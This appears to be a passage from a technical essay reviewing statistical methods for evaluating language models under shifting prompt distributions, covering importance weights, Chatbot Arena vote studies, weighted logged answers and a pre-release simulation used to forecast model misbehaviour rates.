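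The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost by the model trained on other prompts, not a 73% drop in any model's score. If one model scored 0.70 and another 0.71 on every prompt, a perfectly sensitive judge would record a loss rate of 100% for the first. The study also keeps the target prompts fixed and changes the training data, whereas an evaluator keeps the generator fixed and changes the prompts.

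Even so, the results imply that rankings can depend heavily on whose prompts the evaluator uses. The prompts from each type of user served as both a training set and a target. On average, a model trained on group B's prompts beat one trained on group A's in 87% of comparisons on B's prompts, but in only 2% on A's. An evaluator whose benchmark came from one group's prompts would therefore pick the wrong model for the other group. These cases are extreme because each model was trained on one group's prompts.

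The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the measured similarity of the prompts. A change in the mix of prompts could move the win rate from 2% to 87% only by replacing at least 85% of them, but a MAUVE of 0.61 suggests much more overlap than that. The embeddings may not capture the features of a prompt that decide which model wins, in which case weights based on them would be too even to predict the reversal. Repeated prompts may also contribute to the reversal. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template, so a model trained and tested on the same group may have been tested on near-copies of its training prompts.

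The difference over time is smaller because both models' training data covered all the early months, and the better-placed model's data only added some later months.

The differences between locations may partly reflect a few people who wrote many prompts. Both published examples from Pennsylvania are requests for a script about college sports, and both from Massachusetts are requests for a vividly detailed story. If a handful of users wrote most of a region's prompts, a target set of 1,000 prompts contains far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. An evaluator who estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap should then resample users, each with all their prompts, instead of single prompts.

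### From early votes to later ones

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, by Shi, Liu and Zhou (not the group that developed BIS), is the closest to a complete test. It combines importance weights with a natural shift and human votes that stayed hidden until the estimates were final. But it evaluates a predictor of people's preferences rather than a generator's average score.

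The data are comparisons of two models' answers on Chatbot Arena between April 24 and June 26, 2023, with at most one comparison per user. The first two weeks contain 2,816 comparisons with human votes. The next three weeks contain 3,590 comparisons, which a panel of six AI judges labelled afterwards, and the last month contains the 1,499 target comparisons.

Shi, Liu and Zhou used the judges' labels to train a predictor of which of two answers would win. They estimated its AUC on the later human votes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

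The models on the site changed quickly during these two months. To get some overlap between the earlier and later periods, the researchers kept a later comparison only if its models came from families present in both. This reduced the target from 3,027 comparisons to 1,499, so their result doesn't cover the other half. The weights were still uneven within the half they kept.

| Measure | Early human votes | Judges' labels |
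|---|---|---|
| AUC of the domain classifier | 0.802 | 0.628 |
| Effective sample size | 428 of 2,816 | 2,357 of 3,590 |
| 99th percentile of the weights | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Largest weight | 55.1 | 7.4 |

In a few weeks, the early votes had lost 85% of their effective size. If both periods followed normal distributions that differed only in their means, an AUC of 0.802 would imply a loss of 76%. One early comparison carried about 2% of the total weight, twice the limit that Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest. Part of this shift came from the changing models, not the prompts, so an evaluator who studies a single generator would avoid that part.

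The full method is a doubly robust estimate based on the early human votes. It includes a second weighted correction for errors in fitting the predictor to the judges' labels. The table compares it with simpler versions and with the human votes that the researchers revealed at the end.

| Estimate | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No weighted correction | 0.796 | 0.786–0.807 |
| Correction from judges' labels only | 0.819 | 0.805–0.833 |
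| Correction from human votes only | 0.825 | 0.793–0.857 |
| Weighted human votes alone | 0.841 | 0.803–0.878 |
| Both corrections | 0.848 | 0.814–0.881 |
| Revealed votes, cross-fitted predictors | 0.810 | 0.787–0.832 |
| Revealed votes, predictor fitted to all judges' labels | 0.812 | 0.789–0.834 |

The full estimate was the furthest from the revealed values. It was 0.038 above the first value, while the estimate without corrections was 0.014 below it and the estimate corrected only with human votes was 0.015 above it.

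Shi, Liu and Zhou reply that these are different quantities. The full method estimates the AUC of an ideal predictor, the one that an unlimited number of judges' labels would produce, while the revealed votes test predictors fitted to 3,590 labels or fewer. They take the results to support a looser conclusion, that the AUC on later votes is above 0.80. The reply is reasonable, since an ideal predictor may well do better than a fitted one, but it also means that the revealed votes cannot confirm the estimate of 0.848. Chance could also explain much of the gap, because the difference between the two figures would have a standard error of about 0.021 if their errors were independent.

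The reply applies less well to the estimate from the weighted human votes alone, because that estimate is for the fitted predictor itself. It was about 0.03 too high, although its interval includes both revealed values. The results table doesn't include an unweighted AUC for the fitted predictor on the early votes, so readers can't tell from it whether weighting beat the simplest baseline.

The same method looked better when the researchers created the shift themselves. Using census records, they oversampled older people in one source and younger people in the other, then estimated how well a predictor could identify incomes above $50,000. The estimate was 0.707 without corrections and 0.866 with both, compared with 0.855 when calculated from the actual incomes. Age explained the shift in that experiment, and the method could use people's ages. In the Arena data, the relation between the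 recorded features and people's votes may have changed over time, which weights cannot correct.

### Weighted answers to real prompts

Landesberg and Narayan ranked five model configurations using weights on responses, and the rankings were no better than guessing. They weighted logged responses from one configuration, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the scores of the other four. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena users, but GPT-5, not humans, supplied the reference grades.

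The raw weights were extremely uneven, so Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with weights that rise or fall steadily with a cheaper judge's score. They then mixed the rising, falling and equal weights in the proportions that made the estimate least noisy. The last column below shows how many logged answers were typical of the new configuration.

| New configuration | Effective sample size, raw | Stabilised | Typical logged answers |
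|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and system prompt, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful answers | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Stabilising the weights reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of pairs in the right order rose only from 38% to 47%. Error can fall this much with little improvement in ranking because nearly equal weights keep every estimate close to the logged model's average. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the stabilised estimate for the unhelpful configuration could differ from that average by at most 0.09. Such estimates are fairly accurate for configurations similar in quality to the logged model, but they contain almost no information about which configuration is better. The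 error figures also exclude the unhelpful configuration, which the rankings include.

The first row of the table shows a separate problem: the service that computed the probabilities of whole answers was unreliable. The two configurations differed only in their random seed, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.16 would be enough to cause this, which means that a typical weight was wrong by a factor of about three. In an answer of several hundred words, that is a tiny error per word.

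Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage as well as these errors, and derive a lower limit on the standard error of any such weighted estimate:

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²).

σ is the least amount of noise in the grades, α is the share of the new configuration's answers that count as typical (0.9 by definition) and β is the share of logged answers that do. The last factor measures how much the two configurations differ within the typical region. For the three configurations that differed from the logged one, they report that the standard error was 24 to 61 times as large as it would otherwise be. By their formula, coverage accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the increase comes from the last factor. The configuration with a different system prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest overall factor. An evaluator who counts how many target items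 have a counterpart in the source should therefore also check that the proportions are similar.

Running the new configurations worked far better than weighting old answers. Landesberg and Narayan had the cheap judge score fresh answers and used a sample of GPT-5 grades to correct its scores. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and adding the weighted logs did not improve it. The corrected scores were still 0.31 too high for the unhelpful configuration, which they could detect only because they had reference grades for its answers. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 such grades for each configuration.

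All five configurations answered the same prompts, so these results don't test weights on prompts. Very even weights can make predictions based on prompt weights uninformative too.

### Forecasts checked after release

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid importance weights by testing a new model on its own users' prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers had a new model answer recent conversations in place of the old one and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they measured how often it did so in real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

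Across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. The forecasts for one of the three releases, GPT-5.4, were made before the outcome was known. The correlation shows that the method can separate common problems from rare ones. But the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were three times too large, so it doesn't show how accurate the predicted rates were.

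A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. An evaluator who expects a small change may do as well using the previous model's rate.

The simulated conversations still differ from future ones, because the old model wrote the earlier answers, which users then responded to. The researchers isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2 and others they had started with GPT-5.4. Importance weights based only on the user's prompt would not account for this difference.

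Outside groups rarely have access to recent conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public chat data as a substitute. WildChat is an obvious candidate, but the conversations that Seegmiller and Preum used end in May 2024, and prompts had drifted noticeably even within those conversations. Outsiders who have no sample of current prompts have nothing to estimate the weights from. If companies published the shares of topics, languages and conversation lengths in their traffic, outsiders could weight WildChat to match those shares without seeing any private conversations. The weighted data would still lack any kind of request that people began making after the collection ended.
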